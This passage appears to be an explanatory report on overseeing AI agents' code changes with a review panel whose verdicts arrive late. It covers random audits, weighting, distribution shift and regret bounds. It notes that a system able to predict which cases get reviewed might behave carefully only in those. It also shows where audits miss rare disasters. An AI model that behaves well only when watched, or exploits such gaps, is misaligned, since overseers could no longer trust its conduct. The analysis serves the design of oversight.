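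Valdrighi and colleagues tighten the limits by assuming that similar cases have similar probabilities. In their simulation of a lender, the probability changes by at most 0.15 per unit of distance between two applicants. If the same bound held for software changes and the panel objected to 5% of one kind, the objection rate for an unreviewed kind one unit away would lie between 0 and 20%.

In the simulation, which had 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each, the cautious method came closer to the full-label solution than any other method tested. An existing method that reuses data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on accepted cases alone. However, the researchers gave the cautious method the true constant of 0.15. The paper notes that a lender with a fixed cutoff cannot learn this constant from accepted applicants alone. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated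 it using a small set of applicants accepted at random.

### Weighting cases by their chance of review

Suppose the company adds random audits, which are full reviews of cases chosen at random with a known probability. As before, the predictor flags 100 of the 1,000 changes. The panel reviews all 100 and objects to 55. The company then picks 100 of the other 900 changes at random, or one in nine, and the panel objects to 5 of those.

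The panel has objected to 60 of the 200 changes it reviewed, or 30%, which is three times the true rate. Flagged changes make up half of the reviewed cases but only a tenth of all cases. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving each reviewed case a weight of one divided by its probability of review, so each audited change counts as nine.

| Group | Changes | Reviewed | Objections found | Weight | Weighted objections |
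|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 100 | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | – | 100 |

The weighted total is 100 objections in 1,000 changes, the true rate of 10%. In general, let R be 1 for a reviewed case and 0 for any other, let π be the case's probability of review, and let y be the verdict. For N cases the estimate is

(1/N) × the sum of R·y/π.

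The weighted estimate is correct on average because a lottery selects each case for review (R = 1) with probability π, whatever the verdict would be, so R/π averages 1. Engineers can use the same weights in training. If they multiply each reviewed case's squared error by 1/π and count unreviewed cases as zero, the average over all N cases estimates the error they would have measured with every label.

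Without audits, nobody would find any of the 45 objectionable changes that the predictor failed to flag. The audits find only five of them, but they give a rough estimate of the total. The 5% objection rate among audited changes has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or 2.2 percentage points. Unflagged changes are 90% of all changes, so the standard error of the overall objection rate is about 2 points. A 95% confidence interval for the number of objectionable changes among the 900 unflagged changes runs from about 15 to about 100. One month of audits can establish that the predictor misses many objections, but not whether it misses a fifth of them or nearly two-thirds.

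The estimate becomes much more erratic as the probability of review falls. If the company audited only ten of the 900 changes, each audited change would count as 90. There would be a 60% chance that the audits produced no objections, in which case the company would estimate an objection rate of 5.5%. A single objection would raise the estimate to 14.5%.

If a kind of case has no chance of review, no weighting of the reviewed cases can represent it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is normal when people choose which cases to review, because cases that experts find easy to dismiss never get a label. Giving every unflagged case some chance of random review removes this problem.

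### Reasons that the model cannot see

Weights also fail if people select cases for reasons missing from the records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that such hidden reasons distort both a model's predictions and the tests of its accuracy. These reasons can also reverse what the model learns.

Suppose the company has no lottery, and 200 of its 1,000 changes have risky-looking code. The panel reviews all of those and objects to 80, or 40%. Of the 800 changes with routine-looking code, it reviews only the 20 that customers complain about, and it objects to 16, or 80%. Nobody reviews the other 780, which include 4 more objectionable changes, so the true rate for routine-looking code is 20 in 800, or 2.5%. But a predictor that uses only the code will learn that routine-looking code is twice as likely to draw an objection as risky-looking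 code, when it is one-sixteenth as likely.

Weighting the reviewed changes using the predictor's inputs does not fix this. One in 40 of the routine-looking changes got a review, so each reviewed change would count as 40, and the 16 objections would become 640. The correct probabilities of review are 1 for routine-looking changes with a complaint and 0 for those without.

Schubert and colleagues found a reversal like this in hospital data. They trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, which patients would get a stent or bypass surgery. All the training patients had undergone catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among catheterized patients, the models had an AUC between 0.740 and 0.770, where 0.5 is guessing. Among patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, the models' scores were worse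 than guessing at ranking the risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days, with an AUC of 0.381 to 0.478.

The two groups have different outcome measures, which may account for some of the drop in AUC. But the researchers also evaluated models trained on specific diagnoses, using the same untested patients and the same 30-day outcome for each. Models trained on three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. This is probably because doctors catheterize a patient with a normal ECG only if something else alarms them, such as symptoms or a blood test, so a normal ECG can be associated with disease among tested patients.

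In a simulation of this mechanism, weights based only on the model's input did not prevent the reversal, but weights based on the true probabilities of testing did. The latter weights used information that the model never saw. Hospitals rarely know the true probabilities, but a company that runs an audit lottery knows them because it sets them.

### An unpredictable coin

Paul Christiano has proposed random review as a general way to supervise AI systems, which he calls counterfactual oversight. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, a person reviews each decision with a probability of perhaps 0.001%. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano selects cases for review after the system has decided, so any case might turn out to be a training case.

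The guarantee rests on one condition. The coin must be independent of the case, the system's decision, the prediction and the verdict that the overseer would give. For any measure of error L, it is then true that

average of L over reviewed cases = average of L over all cases,

apart from sampling error. This equation does not depend on what kind of model the company uses or how complete its records are. It also holds if the cases have changed since the last retraining, because the audited cases have changed in the same way. The company's own scheme, which reviews every flagged change and one in nine of the others, gives the same guarantee once the engineers apply the weights.

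The error must be calculated using the prediction made before the verdict arrived, since a model retrained on the verdicts may fit the audited cases better than the rest. The equation applies only to the period in which the company drew the sample. If audits take three months, they show how well the predictor performed three months ago.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* concludes that a learner that behaves well on its training data must also behave well on the cases it handles in use. This is true of its average behavior over enough cases, but it doesn't follow that the average is good or that any particular decision is safe.

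The coin flip has to be unpredictable because a system that could predict which cases will be reviewed might be careful only in those. A forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds that the prediction must not influence the label. Reviewers who see "2% chance of an objection" before they start may look less hard, which would make the forecast more likely to come true. The post also warns that a predictor can perform very badly while it adjusts to a new kind of case, even if it never stops learning.

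Random audits are poor at finding rare disasters. If one in 10,000 unflagged changes would be disastrous, a month's 100 audits have a 1% chance of including one. Even if all 100 audits ended in approval, the true objection rate among unflagged changes could still be about 3%, or 27 changes a month, because a 3% rate has a roughly 5% chance (0.97^100) of producing 100 approvals in a row. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the panel would need about 30,000 audits without an objection, which would take 25 years at 100 a month.

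Audits also double the panel's workload. At five hours each, 100 audits take 500 hours a month, and 95 of them end in approval. Christiano's rate of 0.001% would take far less time, but a company with 1,000 changes a month would then audit one change every eight years. Such a low rate suits systems that make millions of decisions, or many similar systems that share one pool of verdicts. Christiano would keep the rate above zero because reviewers need practice and the predictor needs data, although a sophisticated predictor could infer many objections from general knowledge of what people want.

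### Random, targeted and hurried reviews

Because so many audits end in approval, the panel might prefer to focus on suspicious-looking cases. Suppose 200 of the 900 unflagged changes are borderline and include 35 of the 45 missed objections, while the other 700 include 10. The panel has time for 100 audits.

| How the panel chooses 100 audits | Objections found, on average | Estimated objections among all 900 | Standard error |
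|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 900 | 5 | 45 | about 20 |
| 50 at random from the borderline 200, 50 from the other 700 | 9 to 10 | 45 | about 16 |
| 100 at random from the borderline 200, none from the rest | 17 to 18 | none possible | – |

The even split beats the simple lottery on both counts. It oversamples borderline changes but still gives every change a known chance of review, so weights of 4 for borderline changes and 14 for the rest correct for the oversampling. Auditing only borderline changes finds the most objections this month, but it misses any mistakes among the 700 changes that look safest.

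Gaikwad analyzes a related choice, in which a learner can expedite some labels to get them at once. If the learner expedites B labels at random from n cases, and a share q of labels would arrive in time anyway, the effective sample size is nq + B. Suppose 200 of the panel's 1,000 verdicts would arrive in time and the company expedites 100 more. The learner then has the equivalent of 300 labels, which lowers the main term in the bound on its error by about 18%. Like Gaikwad's other upper bounds, this one assumes that the learner knows the true probabilities for cases without a label.

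Gaikwad also tests a targeted rule. It scores each case by how much the models that fit the data so far disagree about it, multiplied by the chance that its label will be late. The learner then expedites the highest-scoring cases. In simulations, this rule did better than random choice at every budget. For the narrower goal of ruling out as many candidate models as possible, it is guaranteed to do at least 63% as well as the best batch of the same size. But Gaikwad has no bound on the resulting prediction error, because the chosen cases are not a representative sample.

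The targeted rule can also miss the mistakes that a self-censoring predictor makes. If every candidate model agrees that a harmful kind of change is safe, disagreement is zero and so is the score, and the learner never sends such changes for review. Random audits can still select them, so a company that adopts a targeted rule should reserve some of its review time for random audits.

In Gaikwad's analysis, an expedited label is the true label delivered sooner. The panel can achieve that by moving a case to the front of the queue, but not by cutting its deliberation from five hours to one. Suppose one-hour reviews miss 30% of objections and raise no false ones. The same 500 hours would then cover 500 audits instead of 100, and the company would on average estimate an overall objection rate of 8.65% instead of 10%. For a single month, the one-hour reviews give a more accurate estimate, with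 a typical error of about 1.5 points, against 2 points for full audits. Over a year with a constant true rate, averaging reduces the random error of full audits to about 0.6 points, while the estimate from one-hour reviews stays about 1.4 points too low.

### Labels that cannot exist

No audit can recover some labels. Many patients are in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and if the outlook seems hopeless, doctors and families may agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can know whether they would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied 2,676 such comatose patients from one American medical center. For 1,650 of them (62%), the label was unknowable for this reason.

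The researchers trained models with ten ways of handling the unknown labels. Some used estimates from a panel of 38 specialists, who judged each patient's chances if treatment had continued. The table shows five of the ten. The last column gives the share of withdrawn patients whose predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to continue treatment.

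| Treatment of unknown labels | AUC on patients with known outcomes | Withdrawn patients at or below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out and use inverse-probability weights | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use the most optimistic of three specialists' estimates | 0.926 | 0.6% |

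All ten models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes. Yet for 323 of the withdrawn patients, or 19.6%, at least one model gave a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. Recalibration could not resolve these disagreements, because the models also ranked the patients differently and the withdrawn patients have no true outcomes to calibrate against.

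Inverse-probability weighting changed little here. Both of its assumptions fail, because patients with clear signs of severe brain damage had almost no chance of continued treatment, and doctors also acted on information that was not in the data, such as what families told them.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had indeterminate outcomes. They scored models separately on known outcomes and on agreement with the specialists. On known outcomes, a neural network trained only on those outcomes had an AUC of 0.882, and one trained to agree closely with the specialists had 0.884. But on the indeterminate cases, the first network's probabilities differed from the specialists' average by 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5.

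The second network agreed more closely with the specialists, but its predictions were much less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The Brier score (average squared error) for these patients rose from 0.116 to 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50%. Part of the agreement came from giving nearly everyone a low chance of recovery. Agreement also doesn't show that the network's predictions were accurate, since nobody can check the specialists' estimates either.

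A company with a review panel is in a better position than these hospitals because it can choose changes to review at random, which takes only reviewers' time. No hospital could ethically continue or withdraw life support at random, and a lender who accepts applicants at random loses money on some of them. The panel can also judge a change months later if the company has kept the code and the surrounding records.

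The exception is a verdict that depends on a change's consequences, because nobody sees what a blocked change would have done. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend predicting something else that is still useful and whose labels can be known. The company could ask the panel to judge each proposal on the information available when the agent made it. A blocked change could then get a verdict like any other, although the panel might still be wrong about what the change would have done.

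## What changes while the verdict is pending

Random audits can show how well the predictor did on the changes agents proposed in a given month. By the time the panel has judged those changes, the agents may be doing different work and the panel may have become stricter. Any such difference between the training cases or verdicts and the current ones is called a distribution shift. Late verdicts make a shift more harmful because the company keeps trusting the pattern the predictor learned until evidence against it arrives.

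### Three quantities that can shift

Let X be the recorded description of a change, and let Y be 1 if the panel would object to it and 0 if not. P(X) is the mix of cases, P(Y) is the overall objection rate, and P(Y given X) is the chance that a change with a particular description draws an objection. A shift in P(Y given X) is concept drift: the same kind of case comes to receive a different verdict. The objection rate depends on the other two quantities:

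P(Y = 1) = sum over all descriptions x of P(x) × P(Y = 1 given x).

Suppose 200 of the company's 1,000 monthly changes look risky and 40% of them draw objections, while the other 800 look routine and 2.5% of them draw objections. The table shows three ways the objection rate could rise.

| What happens | Risky-looking changes | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 100 |
| Agents take on riskier work; each description keeps its objection rate | 267 | 125 |
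| Agents make twice as many objectionable changes, which look as such changes always did | 267 | 200 |
| The mix of cases stays the same; each description draws twice as many objections | 200 | 200 |

Engineers can count risky-looking changes on the day agents propose them, so they see a shift in P(X) at once. Automated monitors can detect such shifts in more complex data. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal representations of recent cases with those of a reference set, and also checks whether the model has become less certain on average. Neither check needs labels. But 267 risky-looking changes could draw either 125 or 200 objections, and 200 could draw either 100 or 200. If P(Y given X) doubles while the cases look the same, engineers can't detect the doubling until verdicts arrive.

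Engineers can go further only by assuming that something has stayed fixed. If P(Y given X) has stayed fixed, they can reweight old verdicts to match the new mix of cases. Risky-looking changes have gone from 20% to 26.7% of the total, so each old verdict on one counts 1.33 times. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines such weights with a correction for selective labels. If the panel reviewed only half of the old risky-looking changes, this correction doubles the weight of each of those verdicts. In tests on intensive-care records, the combined estimator tracked a model's error in a new population better than methods that corrected only one of the two problems. The paper notes that the assumption of a fixed P(Y given X) cannot be tested directly with observable data.

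The alternative, label shift, assumes that P(X given Y) is fixed, so objectionable changes look as they always did and only their number has changed. In the example, 80% of objectionable changes and 13.3% of acceptable ones look risky. If p is the new objection rate, the share of risky-looking changes is 0.80p + 0.133(1 − p), and a share of 26.7% gives p = 20%. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) solves a more general version of this problem on streaming data. The assumption is natural in medicine, where a disease causes its symptoms, but less so for a panel that reads a case and then decides. When such a panel becomes stricter, the typical objectionable case looks different.

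### Sixty days without evidence

Suppose the agents start using a new code library that raises the true objection rate from 10% to 20%. The predictor's inputs don't record which library a change uses, and the cases look the same as before. Every verdict takes 60 days, and the agents propose 2,000 changes before the panel delivers its first verdict on an affected one. The predictor's estimates imply 200 objections to those changes, but there will be 400.

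The company's checks look excellent during those two months because the verdicts that arrive concern older changes. One in ten of these verdicts is an objection, and the predictor is well calibrated on them. In *DT-GOL*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) use the term "blind adaptation zone" for the interval between a shift and the first labels that reflect it.

The engineers notice the shift soon after those labels arrive. By day 63 the panel has judged 100 affected changes and objected to about 20, where the engineers expected 10 with a standard deviation of 3. Correcting the predictor takes longer. If they retrain continuously on the latest 30 days of verdicts, half of the training data on day 75 still predates the shift, and the predicted rate reaches 20% only on day 90. That lag adds about 50 unexpected objections to the original 200. A six-month training window would add about 300, but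 when the objection rate is stable, the longer window estimates it with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.9.

The warning would come sooner if delays varied. If they followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, about 20 objections to affected changes would arrive within the first 20 days, instead of the 10 the engineers expected. The same early count could occur if the panel had only started to object faster, so the engineers would have a reason to investigate but couldn't infer a new objection rate.

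### When the overseer changes its standards

Now suppose that the panel causes the doubling and the agents behave as before. On day 0, after a serious loss of data, the panel starts to object to things it used to let pass. The verdicts it issues the next day concern changes from two months earlier but follow the new standard, so the engineers see about 20 objections in 100 verdicts by day 3 instead of day 63. This time the surprise is in the 2,000 changes already pending on day 0, which will draw 400 objections although the agents proposed them all under the old standard.

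The engineers can often tell the two causes apart by plotting the objection rate by action date and again by verdict date. A new fault in the agents' work produces a jump at some action date, and a stricter panel produces one at some verdict date. This works only if delays vary, because the two plots have the same shape if every verdict takes exactly 60 days. A more direct test is to resubmit some old, already judged changes to the panel without telling it. Their descriptions are the same as before, so if the new verdicts differ from the old ones by more than the panel's usual inconsistency, the panel has changed.

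A change of standards also raises the question of which verdict the model should predict, and better statistics cannot settle it. Work on delayed labels rarely addresses this question. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, for example, give each case a single true label that exists whether or not anyone can see it yet. That fits a fraudulent payment better than a judgment that depends on when the overseer makes it.

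The argument for judging an action by the standards in force at the time is that it is fairer, since the agent, or the company that supplied it, could not have followed a rule that nobody had adopted. If the verdict is meant to decide whether the agent behaved acceptably, later rules are irrelevant. But reviewers would have to set aside what they have since learned, which people do badly, and a predictor trained on such labels would keep predicting approval for practices that the overseer now rejects.

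Reviewers apply the standards in force on the day of review without being asked to. The resulting verdicts are also the ones that take effect, so a company that wants to know how many pending changes it will have to undo should predict them. But the label then depends on how long a change waits in the queue, and two identical changes proposed on the same morning can get opposite labels because one waited a week longer. Predicting the verdict on a change made today also requires anticipating the panel's standards two months from now, and past verdicts may contain no evidence about those.

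The overseer's present standards are the best basis for deciding what agents may do tomorrow, because they reflect everything the overseer has learned and give the training data one consistent meaning. Updating old labels takes a lot of work, since the panel has to review past changes again. If the panel can say which rule it changed, engineers need to send back only the cases that the rule affects. It is also risky to treat the panel's decisions from last week as its present standard. A tired panel with a growing queue may approve more, and a predictor trained on those approvals will learn to be too lenient.

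A company can train on current standards and still assess past conduct by the rules of the time if it stores with each verdict the date of the action, the date of the review and the version of the written standards.

### Why random audits do not remove the lag

Random audits correct for who gets reviewed, but they cannot supply verdicts that the panel has not reached. The safety check that Lamaakal and colleagues propose depends on this difference. Their system takes a window of the most recent cases, obtains labels for a uniform random sample of them, and computes an upper limit on the model's error rate in the window:

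upper limit = error rate in the sample + a margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

Engineers can compute an upper limit on the true error rate that provably holds throughout operation with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The proof makes almost no assumptions about how the cases drift, but it requires the sampled labels to be available by the time of the calculation or after a short fixed delay. If verdicts take 60 days, engineers can compute a valid limit for the window that closed 60 days ago, but not for today's. The margin between the measured error rate and the limit is also wide. With 100 audits, a textbook margin for a single date is 12 percentage points, and one that must hold at every date is wider.

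Moving audits to the front of the queue shortens only the time they spend waiting in it. The backup change described earlier waited 12 days for the panel to start on it and then took another 64 days to judge, so priority would have brought the verdict forward by at most 12 days.

### What late labels cost on image streams

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments that much of the later work builds on. At each step, a small image-recognition network classified a batch of new images. It then received the correct labels for the batch from d steps earlier and trained within a fixed computing budget. The largest stream held 39 million photographs taken between 2007 and 2014, and the task was to identify which of 712 places each came from.

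The network's accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. About half of the loss (4.4 points) came with the first 10 steps of delay, or only 1,280 photographs, while going from 50 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by just 1.1 points. On a stream of landmark photographs, even more of the loss came early, with accuracy falling 7.9 points at a delay of 10 steps and another 1.5 by 100.

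The world doesn't change much in 1,280 photographs. One explanation for part of the early loss, which Botos and colleagues take from earlier work, is that images of the same category arrive in bursts. A model with fresh labels can then guess the next label almost without looking at the picture, and delay removes this shortcut. Agents' proposals may well come in bursts too, and a verdict that takes 60 days will usually arrive after the burst is over.

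Their smallest stream shows concept drift more plainly. The model sees American high-school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013 and predicts whether each student is male or female. When long hair became common among male students around 1970, even the model that received labels without delay lost accuracy, but it soon recovered. Models whose labels came the equivalent of 3 or 17 years late lost more accuracy and took longer to recover.

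Botos and colleagues tested 12 methods, from three families, for learning from new images before their labels arrive. Self-supervised methods learn visual features without labels, for instance by matching two altered copies of the same image. Pseudo-labelling trains a model on its own predictions. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model on the new images, typically to make its predictions on them more confident. With the same amount of compute, none of the 12 beat plain training on the late labels on the three larger streams. Some did on the yearbook portraits, by about two percentage points at most.

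The comparison gave each method the same amount of computation. A self-supervised update takes about twice as much as a plain one, so the plain learner got twice as many updates. When the researchers equalized the number of updates instead, several self-supervised methods were more accurate. One reached 9.6% accuracy, against 7.5% for plain training, with five updates per step on the first tenth of the large photograph stream. A company that spends five hours of expert time on each verdict can easily afford to double its computing, so the negative result is weaker for a verdict predictor than it first appears.

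### Replaying old cases that resemble new ones

Botos and colleagues' own method, importance-weighted memory sampling, changes which old cases the model trains on. It works in four steps:

1. The model predicts a label for each new, unlabelled image.
2. It looks up stored images whose true label matches that prediction.
3. Among those, it draws images at random, with a higher chance for the ones whose internal features are most similar to the new image's.
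4. It trains on the images it drew, with their true labels, in place of the most recently labelled batch.

The extra computing cost is negligible. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to delay the method won back.

| Stream | Delay of 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places (39 million photographs) | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| Landmarks | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Satellite images | 140% | 67% | 45% |
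| Yearbook portraits | 1% | 0% | 0% |

A figure above 100% means the delayed model outperformed the undelayed one. Some of the gain has little to do with similarity. On the landmark stream, replacing the newest labelled batch with randomly chosen old images also raised accuracy considerably, apparently because the plain learner was overfitting to an outdated batch.

The method corrects for shifts in P(X). If landmarks that were popular three years ago become popular again, it retrieves the old labelled pictures of them. It cannot correct for a shift in P(Y given X), because the replayed cases carry their old labels. After the panel turns against shorter backup retention, each new proposal to shorten it would make the method retrieve old proposals that the panel had approved, and training on them would strengthen the outdated prediction. The yearbook result fits this account, because the memory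 held few portraits of long-haired young men from before the fashion changed.

The method also fails when objections are rare. If even the riskiest-looking changes have only a 40% chance of an objection, the predicted label is always "no objection". Step 2 would then retrieve only approved changes for replay. An engineer using the method on verdicts would have to drop that step and select cases by similarity alone.

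### What later work has added

Wang and colleagues tested memory sampling on small tabular datasets, such as credit and medical records, where it ranked below a classical online learner that waits for labels. Their system keeps two models. One trains only on true labels, however late. The other starts as a copy of it, trains on guessed labels for the pending cases, makes one prediction, and is then discarded so that wrong guesses cannot accumulate. In a simulated blind adaptation zone, the combination had an average accuracy of 63.9%, the same as an older method that does not account for delay, but its worst drop was smaller, at 12.7 points against 21.3. The system guesses labels from how the cases are arranged in feature space, so the guesses don't help if verdicts change while the cases look the same.

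Other recent results suggest that some reported gains came from using labels before they would have been available. A 24-hour forecast cannot be fully checked until the 24 hours have passed, yet some published evaluations let a model learn from the complete answer one step later. In *Training on the Future*, Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) reran four adaptation methods on five standard forecasting datasets, providing each answer only once it would have been available. On one dataset, all four methods improved on the unadapted model. On each of the other four, the largest statistically significant improvement was half a percent or less, and at least one method did significantly worse than no adaptation. In their tests of simpler methods, premature labels inflated the apparent gains by up to 110%.

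The paper also tests a policy that a company might adopt without much thought: running several models and using whichever has the best recent record. On a weather dataset, this gave an average squared error of 10.5, against 1.4 for the unadapted model and 0.8 for the median of all the models' predictions. By the time late labels show that a model is failing, the system has relied on it for the whole delay. The median avoids this problem because it needs no feedback, though it fails when most of the models are wrong in the same way. On a dataset where one model was best throughout, using the model with the best recent record beat the median by 10%.

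Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, studied a more modest remedy, which is to predict again for each pending case as verdicts on other cases come in. Across 15 classifiers and 12 data streams, this recovered losses from delay only where concepts were drifting. In the code-library example, 2,000 changes are pending on day 90, when the predictor reaches the right rate. Its original predictions for them add up to about 250 objections, and new ones would add up to 400. The new predictions are useful if the company can still halt or reverse a change, but they come too late for harm already done. Awad and Sengar measure delay as a multiple of the time the drift takes. By that measure, 60 days is short if standards evolve over several years and very long if they change in a week.

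Even systems that choose which labels to request lose accuracy when the labels arrive late. In *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), delays lowered accuracy on a small dataset of textures from 46% to 42%. The same delays did less damage on longer streams, where they took up a smaller share of the stream. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) found in *WISE-ATTA* that the timing of requests also matters. Their system requested at most one label for every two batches of images, when the model was confident about an unusually large part of the batch. Its error rate was 57.2%, compared with 58.0% for the best earlier method, which used twice as many labels. Copying that rule could be risky for a panel, because a predictor can be most confident about exactly the cases on which the overseer has changed its mind.

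### Measuring today's quality without today's verdicts

Prati and de Faria's method estimates a model's current performance while labels are pending. Suppose no verdicts have arrived on this month's 1,000 changes. The predictor flags 100 of them, with an average objection probability of 55%, and gives the other 900 an average of 5%. The method counts each pending change as a fraction of an objection equal to its predicted probability, so the flagged changes contribute 55 expected objections and the rest contribute 45. The estimated catch rate, the share of objectionable changes that the predictor flags, is 55/(55 + 45), or 55%. When a verdict arrives, the system replaces that change's fraction with 1 if the overseer objected and 0 otherwise.

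The fractions come from the predictor's own scores, after a correction that engineers fit to past verdicts. For any group of pending changes, the error in the estimated number of objections is therefore

the sum of (y − p) over the pending changes in the group,

where y is the eventual verdict and p is the fraction entered for it. If the probabilities are calibrated on the pending changes, the errors cancel on average. If not, the estimate inherits the miscalibration. Suppose a hidden shift adds 100 objectionable changes, all among the 900 that the predictor didn't flag. The true catch rate falls to 55/200, or 27.5%, while the interim estimate stays at 55%. Refitting the correction cannot help in time, since the verdicts it needs are late too.

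On airline delay records, Prati and de Faria found that an uncorrected classifier's interim accuracy estimate differed by 9.0 percentage points from the accuracy measured on arrived labels. The classifier was overconfident by 9.1 points. On credit card transactions, they simulated a policy under which most flagged payments never got a label. The interim estimate of F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.947, while the true value was 0.012. The estimate was so high because it relied on the model's raw scores, which in effect counted nearly all of its flags as correct.

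Corrected scores were much more accurate, but not in every test. In a simulated lending stream with selective labels, the catch rate measured on arrived labels was 43 points too low, while the interim estimate was 1 point too high. On the card transactions, the corrected estimate was within about 1 point of the true catch rate when labels arrived immediately, but 14 points too low when they were delayed. In another simulation, every label eventually arrived, but positive labels took 12 times as long as negative ones. The interim estimate was then 5.5 points too high, while the catch rate measured on arrived labels alone was almost correct.

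Weighting the labels that had arrived by their known chance of review brought the estimated catch rate within half a point of the true rate on both real datasets where the researchers tested it at length. If verdicts take 60 days, a company with an audit lottery can therefore report an audited catch rate for the period that ended 60 days ago and a separate interim estimate for the period since. Merging the two would hide how little evidence supports the recent part. If the company tracks quality over only the latest 30 days, that window contains no verdicts, and the dashboard figure is based entirely on the predictor's own estimates.

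Once verdicts arrive, detecting a shift correctly depends on which metric is tracked. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, the share of positive cases fell from 50% to 5% while the classifier stayed the same, and F1 dropped from 0.85 to 0.36. An alarm on F1 would have sent engineers looking for a fault that didn't exist. Prati and de Faria instead track the catch rate and the share of acceptable cases that the model leaves unflagged. Each is calculated only from cases with the relevant verdict, so a change in the share of positive cases alone does not affect either.

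The drawback is that the detector can update its estimate of the catch rate only when a positive case arrives. In their simulations, with immediate labels, it flagged a 20-point fall in the catch rate 19% of the time after about 25 positive cases and 85% of the time after about 250. Even if the panel reviewed every change, the company would need two and a half months to accumulate 250 objections at 100 a month, on top of the 60-day wait. With the audit scheme described earlier, it would take longer, because missed objections are found only through the audits, at about five a month.

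## How much delay costs a learner in theory

When the new code library doubled the objection rate, the hypothetical company faced 200 unexpected objections before the first relevant verdict arrived. That number would differ for another company, but researchers in online learning, the study of learners that make one prediction after another and improve as feedback comes in, have worked out how much worse delay can make a learner's predictions in general.

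No learner can guarantee a small total loss, because the cases may be unpredictable. Theorists instead measure regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice, picked with hindsight and used in every round. Suppose the panel objects to 100 of 1,000 changes. The best fixed prediction is a 10% chance of objection, with a total squared error of 90. A learner that starts at 50% and improves might end with a total of 95, so its regret is 5. The single choice can also be a prediction rule, such as one set of model weights. If regret per decision shrinks toward zero, the learner ends up doing about as well as the best fixed rule. Unlike the sample-size results for censored labels, regret includes the mistakes a learner makes while it waits for labels.

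*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) defines the delay of a prediction as the number of further predictions the learner makes before the feedback arrives. A two-month review is a delay of 2,000 if a company's agents propose 1,000 changes a month, but a delay of zero if they propose one change a quarter. This is the right unit because it counts the decisions that one mistaken belief can affect before anyone discovers the mistake.

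After its first two months, the company also has about 2,000 verdicts outstanding at any moment. Ryabchenko and colleagues prove that the sum of all delays equals the sum of the backlogs at each decision. Engineers can therefore track the total delay by adding up the number of outstanding verdicts each time an agent acts. The longest delay is a worse guide. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* that losing the first label makes the longest delay as long as the entire run, even if no other label is ever outstanding.

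### When the cases follow a fixed pattern

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay is fairly cheap in stochastic problems. Here each outcome is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes, and the delays are unrelated to the outcomes. For a learner that chooses among a finite number of options, they prove that

expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + the sum over options of (gap × most labels outstanding).

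The gap is how much worse an option is than the best one, on average. Suppose the company can run its agents in two configurations, one that draws objections to 10% of changes and one that draws them to 20%. The gap is 0.10 and at most 2,000 verdicts are outstanding, so delay adds at most 200 expected objections. These are the extra objections from using the worse configuration until the first verdicts arrive, so their number doesn't grow with how long the company runs its agents.

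With more options, the order of the trials matters. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, compare a standard algorithm that always picks the most promising option with one that rotates through the options still in contention. To get 100 verdicts on each of ten configurations, rotation takes about 3,000 changes, with 1,000 for the trials and 2,000 for a single shared wait. The standard algorithm may have to wait separately for each configuration, which takes up to 21,000 changes.

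Lancewicki and colleagues also show that the effect of delay depends heavily on whether delays are related to outcomes. If they are unrelated, the learner's added loss depends on how long half the verdicts take to arrive, even if some never do. If objections and approvals take different times, their guarantee depends on how long it takes until the unseen share is only a quarter of the gap, because the unseen verdicts have to be too few to reverse the comparison. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. Half the verdicts arrive within 42 days, but with a gap of 10 percentage points, the learner has to wait for 97.5% of them, which takes 221 days.

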